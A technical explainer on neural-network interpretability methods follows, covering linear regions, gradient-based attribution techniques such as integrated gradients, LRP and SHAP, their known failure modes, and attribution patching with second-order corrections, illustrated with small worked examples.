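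Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the affine maps directly, which avoids assuming that similar codes have similar maps. They computed a map for every MNIST training image and ran k-means separately for each of the ten outputs. They then replaced each test image's maps with the nearest cluster centres. With 10 centres per output, an Inception network's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 96.6%, but a ResNet's fell to 81.7%. With one centre per output, the Inception network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance.

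This is good evidence that the Inception network's many regions contain a lot of redundancy. Ten maps still can't replace the network, because finding the nearest centre requires running it. The choice of centre may also reveal the digit, in which case the gates have already done much of the classification.

### Objections to regions as units

A network has far too many regions to interpret one at a time. He et al. found that almost every training example had its own code, except in narrow networks. Sattelberg et al. found that fewer than 1% of MNIST images shared a region with another image. A region therefore rarely contains two examples to compare. Any interpretation has to group regions, and the result depends on the distance measure and clustering method used.

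Clusters also can't be combined the way directions can. Black and colleagues point out that clustering is like using a dictionary of directions in which only one entry can be active at a time. If 20 features can each be on or off independently, 20 directions can describe every combination, but it would take about a million clusters to give each combination its own. Black and colleagues suggest looking for a dictionary of directions in the codes.

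Random networks also have linear regions, so finding them doesn't show what a network has learned. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the codes of handwritten digits in two dimensions and found ten clear clusters in the penultimate layer of a trained network, but no structure in the same layer before training. The first hidden layer, however, had some structure even before training. Similar images fall on the same side of most hyperplanes, whatever the weights, so clusters in an early layer may reflect the data more than the network.

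Neel Nanda, whose Othello-GPT study was described earlier, objected that the polytope lens rests on a misunderstanding of how researchers use directions. They look for meaningful directions in the activations between nonlinear steps, and expect the nonlinear steps to turn old features into new ones. In the XOR network, x₁ and x₂ are directions in the input and XOR is a direction in the hidden layer. Scaling the input changes the gates because the network is computing XOR, and this does not make the description of either layer wrong.

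Nanda's objection is persuasive as a defence of linear representation, because the scaling experiment tests only linear response. But the experiment is evidence against assuming that a direction has the same downstream effect at every length.

In reply to comments, Sharkey, a lead author on the polytope paper, said that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. If every boundary passes through the origin, as in a ReLU network without biases, scaling an activation never changes its region, so regions are essentially sets of directions. He also agreed that normalisation in transformers may favour meaningful directions. But making one feature stronger relative to the others can still switch gates.

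Each combination of features produces its own interference, so Black and colleagues argue that even with a complete dictionary of directions, it's hard to predict which gates will be on without running the network. Describing activations by linear region was meant to address this problem. A dictionary might be enough if the interference were always negligible on the inputs of interest.

Some later work also looks beyond single directions but doesn't use gates to define regions. Janiak and colleagues identified their stable regions, which are much larger than polytopes, from the model's output. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* examines how the directions learned by sparse autoencoders relate to curved structures, which a single line captures only partly. For finding out whether two activations are equivalent in a language model, the interpolation test described earlier is more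 direct than comparing their codes.

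## Attributing an output to its inputs with gradients

Clusters of codes or activations describe groups of inputs. To explain a single output, people more often use an attribution method, which gives a score to each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image or each word of a sentence. They interpret a score either as how the output would change if that part changed, or as how much of the current output that part accounts for. In a linear model without a constant, the weights determine both quantities, but in a network the two can have opposite signs.

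### Six ways to score an input

Let f be a single output, such as the score for one class. The plain gradient, or saliency, is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ for each input xᵢ. Using it to predict the effect of changing the inputs assumes that f is linear over the whole change. In the XOR network at (0.9, 0.6), the gradient is (−1, −1), so a small increase in either input lowers the output.

Gradient times input is xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model without a constant, these products add up to the output. Treating them as contributions to a network's output in the same way assumes that the local map has no constant and applies all the way from the input to zero. At (0.9, 0.6) the products are −0.9 and −0.6. Their sum is −1.5, but the output is 0.5, because the sum leaves out the local map's constant of 2.

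Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. You choose a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, average the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, and multiply by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method doesn't require f to be linear, but it reduces f's behavior along the line to one average slope per input. In a ReLU network, these slopes are the average of the Jacobians of the regions that the line crosses, weighted by the share of the line in each region. From (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.6), the gradient is (1, 1) for the first two-thirds of the line and (−1, −1) for the rest. The average is (1/3, 1/3), so the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up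 to 0.5.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time, keeping the total the same. Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢWᵢⱼ be the amount that unit i contributes to unit j. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, then unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ·Rⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε·sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ))

where a small ε prevents division by zero. Relevance passes through an activation function unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. This treats each gate as a constant, so the linear assumption is the same as for the frozen linear map. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) accordingly implements LRP as gradient times input with altered derivatives.

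LRP's attributions also depend on whether each unit's total includes its bias. If it does, LRP gives −0.9 and −0.6 in the XOR network, the same as gradient times input. If the total leaves out the bias, as in the formula above, LRP gives 0.3 and 0.2, which match integrated gradients only because both hidden units weight the two inputs equally.

LIME fits a linear model w·x + c to the network's outputs on random variations of the input, usually with a penalty on large weights, and uses w as the scores. It assumes the network is close to linear across the region it samples. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. With Gaussian noise and no penalty, LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same scores as the number of samples grows.

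The table gives the scores at (0.9, 0.6), with the effect of removing each input for comparison:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| LRP, biases included in the totals | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| LRP, biases left out | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| LIME or SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Output minus output with that input set to 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

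Integrated gradients give both inputs positive scores, even though setting either one to zero raises the output. The scores correctly divide the output's rise from 0 to 0.5 along the line, but they don't predict what happens when only one input changes.

### A zero slope where the input matters

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mentions gradient times input as a way to address saturation, but here it also gives zero, because the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give the correct total of 1. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its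 average is 1/2, which is then multiplied by the input change of 2.

As with the activation plateaus described earlier, saturation shows up as a near-zero gradient for an input whose replacement changes the output a lot. The gradient is still correct for tiny changes to the input, which barely affect the output. Saturation is common when the output is a probability. If a logistic function converts a score into a probability of 0.999, its slope at that point is about 0.001, so every gradient is multiplied by about 0.001. Taking the gradient of the score instead removes this cause, but not saturation inside the network.

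### Slopes that differ between neighbouring inputs

A gradient can also be large and correct at one input but useless as a guide to neighbouring inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradients of untrained ReLU networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The networks had one input, one output and 200 units per layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with little correlation between the gradients at neighbouring inputs.

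Balduzzi and colleagues explain the fall in correlation between gradients by counting paths. A gradient is a sum over all the paths through active units. For two typical inputs, they assume that half of the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, so the inputs share half of their active units. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is therefore 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections slow this decline because they let part of the signal bypass each layer. With both skip connections and batch normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, and they estimate it at 0.1 for a network with 100 layers. Multiplying each layer's contribution by 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.7.

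All of this applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink during training. For a trained network, you can measure it by changing the input slightly, checking that the output barely changes, and comparing the attribution maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in a comparison of 13 attribution methods on 1,000 photographs. The plain gradient had an instability score of 0.77 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with skip connections, and 2.69 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad reduced these to 0.24 and 0.70.

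A stable map can still be uninformative. The most stable method on ViT-B/16 was attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers and ignores everything else. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object 64% of the time, compared with about 61% for a random pixel. SmoothGrad's averaged gradient is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, so a smooth map may describe a function that the network doesn't compute.

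### Baselines and sampling widths

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero. In the XOR network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give an output of exactly zero. The gradient is (−1, −1) along the whole path from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.6), so the scores are (−0.1)(−1) = 0.1 and (−0.4)(−1) = 0.4. With (0, 0) as the baseline, they were 0.3 and 0.2. Both pairs add up to 0.5, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. An input that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so black pixels score zero against a black baseline even if they affect the output.

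The path affects the scores too. To compute Shapley values, which the method SHAP estimates, we switch the inputs from the baseline to their actual values one at a time and average each input's effect over all possible orders. At (0.9, 0.6) with the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.1. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients from zero give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

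For LIME and SmoothGrad, the choice is how far to spread the samples. At (0.6, 0.2) in the XOR network, the gradient is (1, 1). With Gaussian noise, the average slope for each input is:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average slope |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | −0.17 |

The narrow cloud lies mostly on the rising piece, while the wide one includes enough of the falling piece to reverse the slope's sign. Both slopes are correct for their widths. If the ranking or the signs change between plausible baselines or widths, it's worth reporting the range of results or choosing the baseline or width that matches the change you care about. LIME's fitting error is also worth reporting, because it shows how poorly one linear model describes the cloud.

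We can check the numerical integration by summing the integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. In the XOR network, 20 evenly spaced evaluations give a sum of 0.45 instead of 0.5, and 300 give 0.5. A correct sum does not show whether the individual scores are useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods pass such a test trivially.

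### Relevance propagation in transformers

Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for dividing a product's relevance between its factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP. CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed and passes all the relevance to the value vectors. If you also hold normalisation fixed, this is equivalent to multiplying the frozen linear map by the input, apart from biases. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values, then passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

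Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network calculates (2 × 3) × 4, the relevance of 24 is split into 12 for the 4 and 12 for the bracket, which is split again into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. If it calculates 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The scores differ even though the function is the same and setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the whole 24. Gradient times input gives each number 24 in both cases, but these scores add up to 72 instead of 24. Sundararajan et al. had already found that LRP can give different scores for two ReLU networks that compute the same function.

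AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a linear approximation, which adds further error. When several attention scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal and their derivatives differ little between tokens, although removing one token could change the result considerably.

You et al. tested CP-LRP, which holds attention fixed, and AttnLRP, which passes relevance through the attention weights, on a BERT transformer they had trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with the measured effect of removing each input, even though AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete many inputs in order of their scores. Holding attention fixed helped most in the middle and later layers, while passing relevance through the attention weights could be better in early layers. Holding attention fixed ignores part of the computation, but this can give a better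 estimate than correcting for that part inaccurately.

The effect of removing one input is also an incomplete standard, because it misses inputs that back each other up. Suppose the output is 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero. To find such backups, you have to remove inputs together.

### Randomisation tests

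Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some attribution maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, and proposed two tests for attribution methods. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those from a normally trained network. If a method explains what a network has learned, the maps should differ in each test.

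The plain gradient passed the weight randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient by setting negative values to zero at every ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, because both methods multiply by the input, which is the same for every network. But the correlation between their signed scores before and after randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

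Later work has narrowed the conclusions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that the maps change when the weights are randomised if the method leaves the gradients unmodified. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. Each image in its test contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and separate models were trained to identify one or the other. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave different maps for a random model. The randomisation tests remain useful for detecting maps that ignore the weights, but a map that passes them isn't necessarily accurate.

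### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a score can tell you how a model behaves near an input, for instance whether its output rises or falls as one feature increases. They prove that for a large group of methods, no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

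1. The method is complete. If the baseline is a set of inputs instead of one, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over that set.
2. The method is linear, which here means that if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
3. The baseline lies at least partly outside the window around x that you are asking about.
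4. The model could be any function that has one of the behaviours in question inside the window and continues outside it as a continuous function with two linear pieces.

Integrated gradients and SHAP meet the first two conditions. ReLU networks meet the fourth if they are large enough, because they can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function. An example with one input shows why this is enough. Let x = 2 with a baseline of 0, and compare

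f(x) = x/2  and  g(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5).

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1. But near x = 2, f has a slope of 1/2 and g has a slope of −1. You can combine any local behaviour with any score by bending the function between the window and the baseline. The argument extends to models with many inputs because the linearity condition fixes the score when only one input affects the output.

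The test's sensitivity is its lowest success rate on models with one behaviour, and its specificity is its lowest success rate on models with the other. The two add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss. This bound describes the worst case over all models that the fourth condition allows, so the scores could still be informative for networks produced by training. To address this gap, Bilodeau and colleagues study the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that, under mild conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these functions.

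They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all methods were close to guessing on images. The image result is harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, and people usually look at larger areas of an attribution map.

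The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that you can use it to answer the sensitivity question perfectly for a small enough window. You can also evaluate the model repeatedly with the feature changed. For ten pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations detect an output change of 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this approach works best for a few chosen features.

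One can also score features in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores.

### Recent tests on transformers

Most of the evidence for attribution methods comes from convolutional networks, and Nishankar and colleagues found that it transfers poorly. They ranked the methods separately on eight image networks, and the average correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.35. The table shows how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object, and what share of the total score fell within the object's exact outline.

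| Method | In box, ResNet-50 | In box, ViT-B/16 | In outline, ResNet-50 | In outline, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | not measured | not measured |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | not measured | not measured |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

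On the transformer, the highest-scoring pixel from a gradient or from integrated gradients was barely more likely to lie in the box than a random pixel. AttnLRP did better, at 0.83. These measures test whether a map finds the object, which isn't always what the network uses. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when a butterfly sits on a leaf, the leaf may contribute to the prediction. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score, so their comparison doesn't test whether the signs are right.

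*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested the signs of attribution scores, using 116 sparse autoencoder features in place of pixels. It compared each feature's score with the effect of steering the model along that feature at the last token. With a linear probe, SHAP and integrated gradients scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect, but their correlation with its direction was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction. The pattern was similar for a small nonlinear network, where the correlation with size was 0.28.

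The difference makes sense for a linear model, where SHAP and integrated gradients multiply the weight by the feature's value minus its baseline. The score therefore changes sign when the feature is below its baseline, even though increasing the feature has the same effect. The result agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem and suggests that these scores are safer for shortlisting features than for deciding which way to change them.

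### Which method for which question

The best way to measure the effect of a change is usually to make it and rerun the network, if you can. Gradients are useful when there are too many inputs to test one by one. The same reasoning applies to a model's internal components. The final column gives a check that can expose the most likely failure.

| Question | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| What would a tiny change in each input do? | Plain gradient | Make a few small changes and compare |
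| What would removing or replacing an input do? | Replace it and rerun, after shortlisting by gradient times the change | Test some low-scoring inputs, in case of saturation |
| How does the difference from a reference input divide among the inputs? | Integrated gradients | Check the sum, then try another reasonable baseline |
| How do the inputs add up to the output if gates and attention stay fixed? | LRP or the frozen linear map | Account for the biases, and try another rule for products |
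| What is the average trend over a range of inputs? | SmoothGrad or LIME | Repeat with other widths, and report LIME's fitting error |
| Do several inputs act together or replace one another? | Change them separately and as a group | Compare the joint effect with the sum |

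## Estimating the effect of internal changes with gradients

You can measure an input's effect directly by replacing it and rerunning the network. Activation patching does the same with a component inside the network, such as a neuron, a layer's output or an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer). For example, to find which parts of a language model produce the answer "Spain" after "City: Barcelona, Country:", you run the model on this prompt and on a matching one about Beijing. You then rerun the Barcelona prompt, but give one component the activation it had on the Beijing prompt.

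Let M be a single number computed from the output, such as the score for "Spain" minus the score for "China". If the component's activation is a in the run you are patching into and a + δ in the other run, its true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Attribution patching estimates this effect from the gradient of M at a:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

Attribution patching saves computation. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching needs two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradient for every component at once.

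The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly over the whole distance δ. In the XOR network, patching s from 0.8 to 1.5 lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.5, so the true effect is −0.3. But the gradient at 0.8 is 1, so the estimate is +0.7. Patching s from 1.5 to 0.8 also gives an estimate of +0.7, while the true effect is +0.3.

### Patch neurons after their activation function

You can easily avoid part of this error by treating the unit's output, rather than its input, as the component. In the same example, the input to the second hidden unit goes from −0.2 to 0.5, so its output rises from 0 to 0.5. Its output weight is −2, so the true effect is −1. The gate is off at the start, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero, and so is the estimate. The gradient with respect to the output is −2, which gives an estimate of exactly −1.

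An exact patch gives the same result before or after a neuron's activation function, but a gradient estimate can differ, so Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that in Pythia-2.8B, a language model with smooth activation functions, the gradient estimate had a median error of 35% for neuron inputs and 6% for neuron outputs.

### Useful rankings from inaccurate estimates

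In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. They kept the edges with the largest estimated effects and compared them with circuits (the subnetworks responsible for a task) that earlier researchers had identified. On two of three tasks, this recovered the circuits better than ACDC, an automated method that patches edges and measures the effects directly.

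The estimates themselves were poor. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took as a sign that attribution patching roughly doubles the true effects. But the slope may only reflect the scatter, since a correlation of √0.27, or about 0.52, would give a slope of about 0.52 if both sets of scores had the same spread. The outliers are better evidence of overestimation. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation towards its replacement in these cases, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

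Some choices of M can't work. For example, the KL divergence from the original output is zero before any change and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there and every gradient is zero.

### Important components with near-zero estimates

You find out that an estimate is too high as soon as you patch that component exactly, but you may never check an important component if its estimate is low. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for causes of these misses in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and found two.

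Saturated attention is one cause of inaccurate gradient estimates. If only one token's attention score changes, its weight is a logistic function of that score. Suppose the score, relative to the other tokens, falls from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.015. The gradient therefore often greatly underestimates the effect of changing queries and keys, the vectors that determine these scores. This can be fixed by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the steps after the weights. Kramár and colleagues do this for all queries and keys with less compute than two forward passes in total.

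The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise M by 1 through its direct path to the output and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the effect through later layers by 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues disrupt such cancellations by running one backward pass per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This method helps less when you average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

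Attribution patching with both changes is called AtP\*. Even without the changes, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the alternatives tested, such as patching random groups of components. It was only somewhat less effective for a pair of unrelated text extracts than for carefully matched prompts.

### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its rules hold the same quantities constant as a frozen linear map does, except in units such as SwiGLU, which multiply two input-dependent quantities. In those units, the rules give each quantity half the relevance. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

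RelP was tested on indirect object identification, with prompts such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the answer is "Jessica". The test used 100 prompt pairs and eight models, and compared estimates from RelP and from ordinary gradients with the results of exact patching. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's neuron layers, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved the correlation most for these outputs and for the residual stream.

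A frozen map generally doesn't predict small changes, but a patch is often a large change. In the earlier Swish example, the frozen slope at x = 1 gives exactly the right answer if the replacement is 0, while the derivative overestimates the drop. If the replacement is 2, the derivative is closer. Since neither slope is always better, the reason to use RelP is its measured accuracy. RelP doesn't improve on the gradient at ReLU gates, where the two slopes are equal, so its basic rule still returns +0.7 in the XOR network.

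*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces another modified gradient, GIM. It adjusts the temperature of the softmax in the backward pass, holds layer normalisation fixed and normalises gradients. GIM is mainly meant to correct for what the paper calls attention self-repair. Suppose two tokens have equally high attention scores and carry the same content. If you lower one score, the softmax shifts weight to the other token and the output barely changes, so each score has almost no gradient.

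An exact patch of one of these scores would also show little effect. A method that corrects for self-repair may therefore find better circuits and still predict single patches badly. Zhang and Wang's results are consistent with this. For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, GIM's estimates were worse than uncorrected ones in 12 of 13 model-task combinations. But in a separate test on all heads of Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

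### Adding the second derivative

Instead of changing the gradient, Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor series. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. Then

Δ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

The term with H is the leading error of attribution patching, and Φ is what remains. If L₃ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the path from a to a + δ, then Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6 in size. The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate in three steps:

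1. Compute the gradient g = ∇M(a) in a way that allows you to differentiate it again.
2. Differentiate the number g · δ with respect to a, holding δ fixed. The result is the vector Hδ, which you get without ever forming H.
3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it and add it to the estimate.

A large δ can make this correction overshoot. For example, patching a from 0 to 3 in M(a) = 1 − e⁻ᵃ has a true effect of 0.95. The gradient estimate is 3, and adding the second-order term of −4.5 gives −1.5, which has a larger error. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides δ into K equal parts, recomputes the gradient and the second-order term at the start of each part, and adds up the results. In this example, five steps give 0.88 and ten give 0.93. In general, the upper bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K².

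They tested both versions on five families of models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. Besides indirect objects, the tasks were factual completion and Greater-Than, in which a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should lead to a later year. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Before correction, it ran from 7.4% to 68.7% across 14 combinations of model and task. Half of them are in the table:

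| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.41% | 0.62% | not reported |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
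| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

The largest improvement is for Gemma-2-2B on the Greater-Than task, but it needs some caution because Zhang and Wang note that Gemma is incompatible with this task, as it splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens. They leave its other entries blank. Pythia-410M shows the overshoot on indirect objects, where a single step more than doubles the error.

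A second-order correction can recover an important head that attribution patching ranks too low. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11), which detects repeated tokens, has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates this effect as 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a shortlist of 20 heads would omit it. The second-order estimate is 0.404, which raises the head to 12th. The corrected top 20 contains all 20 of the heads that exact patching ranks highest, up from 19 without the correction.

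### What the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. This must be true for attention heads, because they patch a head's output, which comes after any nonlinearity inside the head. But their results for neurons suggest that most of the error comes from the activation function. Patching after the activation function instead of before it leaves the true effect unchanged but lowers the median error from 35% to 6%, and this drop must come from no longer linearising that function.

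The paper supports this conclusion by comparing the second derivative of M with f″(z), the second derivative of the neuron's activation function f at its input z. Their correlation was only 0.04, and using ½f″(z)δ² as the correction gave errors above 750%. But by the chain rule, the activation function contributes f″(z) times the gradient of M with respect to the neuron's output. The formula leaves out this gradient, which differs in size and sign between neurons, so the poor result doesn't rule out a local correction that includes it.

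The large errors on factual tasks may not come from curvature. With enough steps, integrated gradients along the path from a to a + δ should recover the exact effect, and Zhang and Wang treat this method as the upper limit on accuracy. But with ten steps it left an error of 63.9% for Pythia-410M on factual prompts. On indirect objects, it left 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35, so more steps didn't help. The remaining error probably comes from a mismatch between the patch they measured and the path they integrated along, or from some other source that no Taylor correction can remove.

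Their comparison with AtP\* is also weak evidence. They tested AtP\* on head outputs, but one of its two changes applies only to queries and keys. They also describe the other change, as reimplemented, differently than Kramár and colleagues do.

### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to decide which estimates to distrust. Their reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

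R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a) · δ|.

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. For L4H11, the correction is 0.404 − 0.174 = 0.23, so R is 0.23/0.174, or 1.32. The suggested threshold is between 0.1 and 0.3. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, with a threshold of 0.1, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

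The score identifies accurate estimates more reliably than inaccurate ones. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had errors that large, but only about 3% of unflagged ones did. In another test on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, so it's worth calibrating the threshold on some exact patches of your own.

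### Why one step fails in a ReLU network

In a pure ReLU network with a linear readout, the second-order correction is zero wherever you can compute it. The correction depends on the Hessian of M at the starting point. Within a linear region, M is an affine function of the activation, so the Hessian is zero. At a boundary between regions, the gradient jumps and the Hessian doesn't exist.

For the patch from s = 0.8 to s = 1.5, the corrected estimate is still +0.7. The reliability score is zero, the best possible value, although the estimate has the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang's error bound doesn't apply here, because it assumes that M has continuous second derivatives along the path.

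Taking several steps does help, because each one uses the gradient of the region it starts in:

| Steps | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 5 | −0.14 | −0.30 |
| 10 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| 100 | −0.294 | −0.30 |

The second-order terms are zero at every step, so you can skip them and average the gradients along the path, as integrated gradients does. The error bound falls in proportion to 1/K, rather than 1/K² as for a smooth network, because the step that contains the gate change uses the wrong slope for part of its length.

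Zhang and Wang don't test this case. All their models use smooth gates, and attention and normalisation add more curvature. But a smooth gate can cause a similar failure when the patch starts far from the bend. If the input to a GELU unit goes from −4 to 2, the output rises by 1.95. The gradient predicts a change of −0.003, and the second-order correction makes this −0.037, which is slightly worse. The score is about 11 here, so it would at least flag the estimate.

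### What a correction costs

The correction in the formula applies to one component patched alone. Computing it takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, while an exact patch takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. Exact patching is therefore the better choice for a handful of flagged components.

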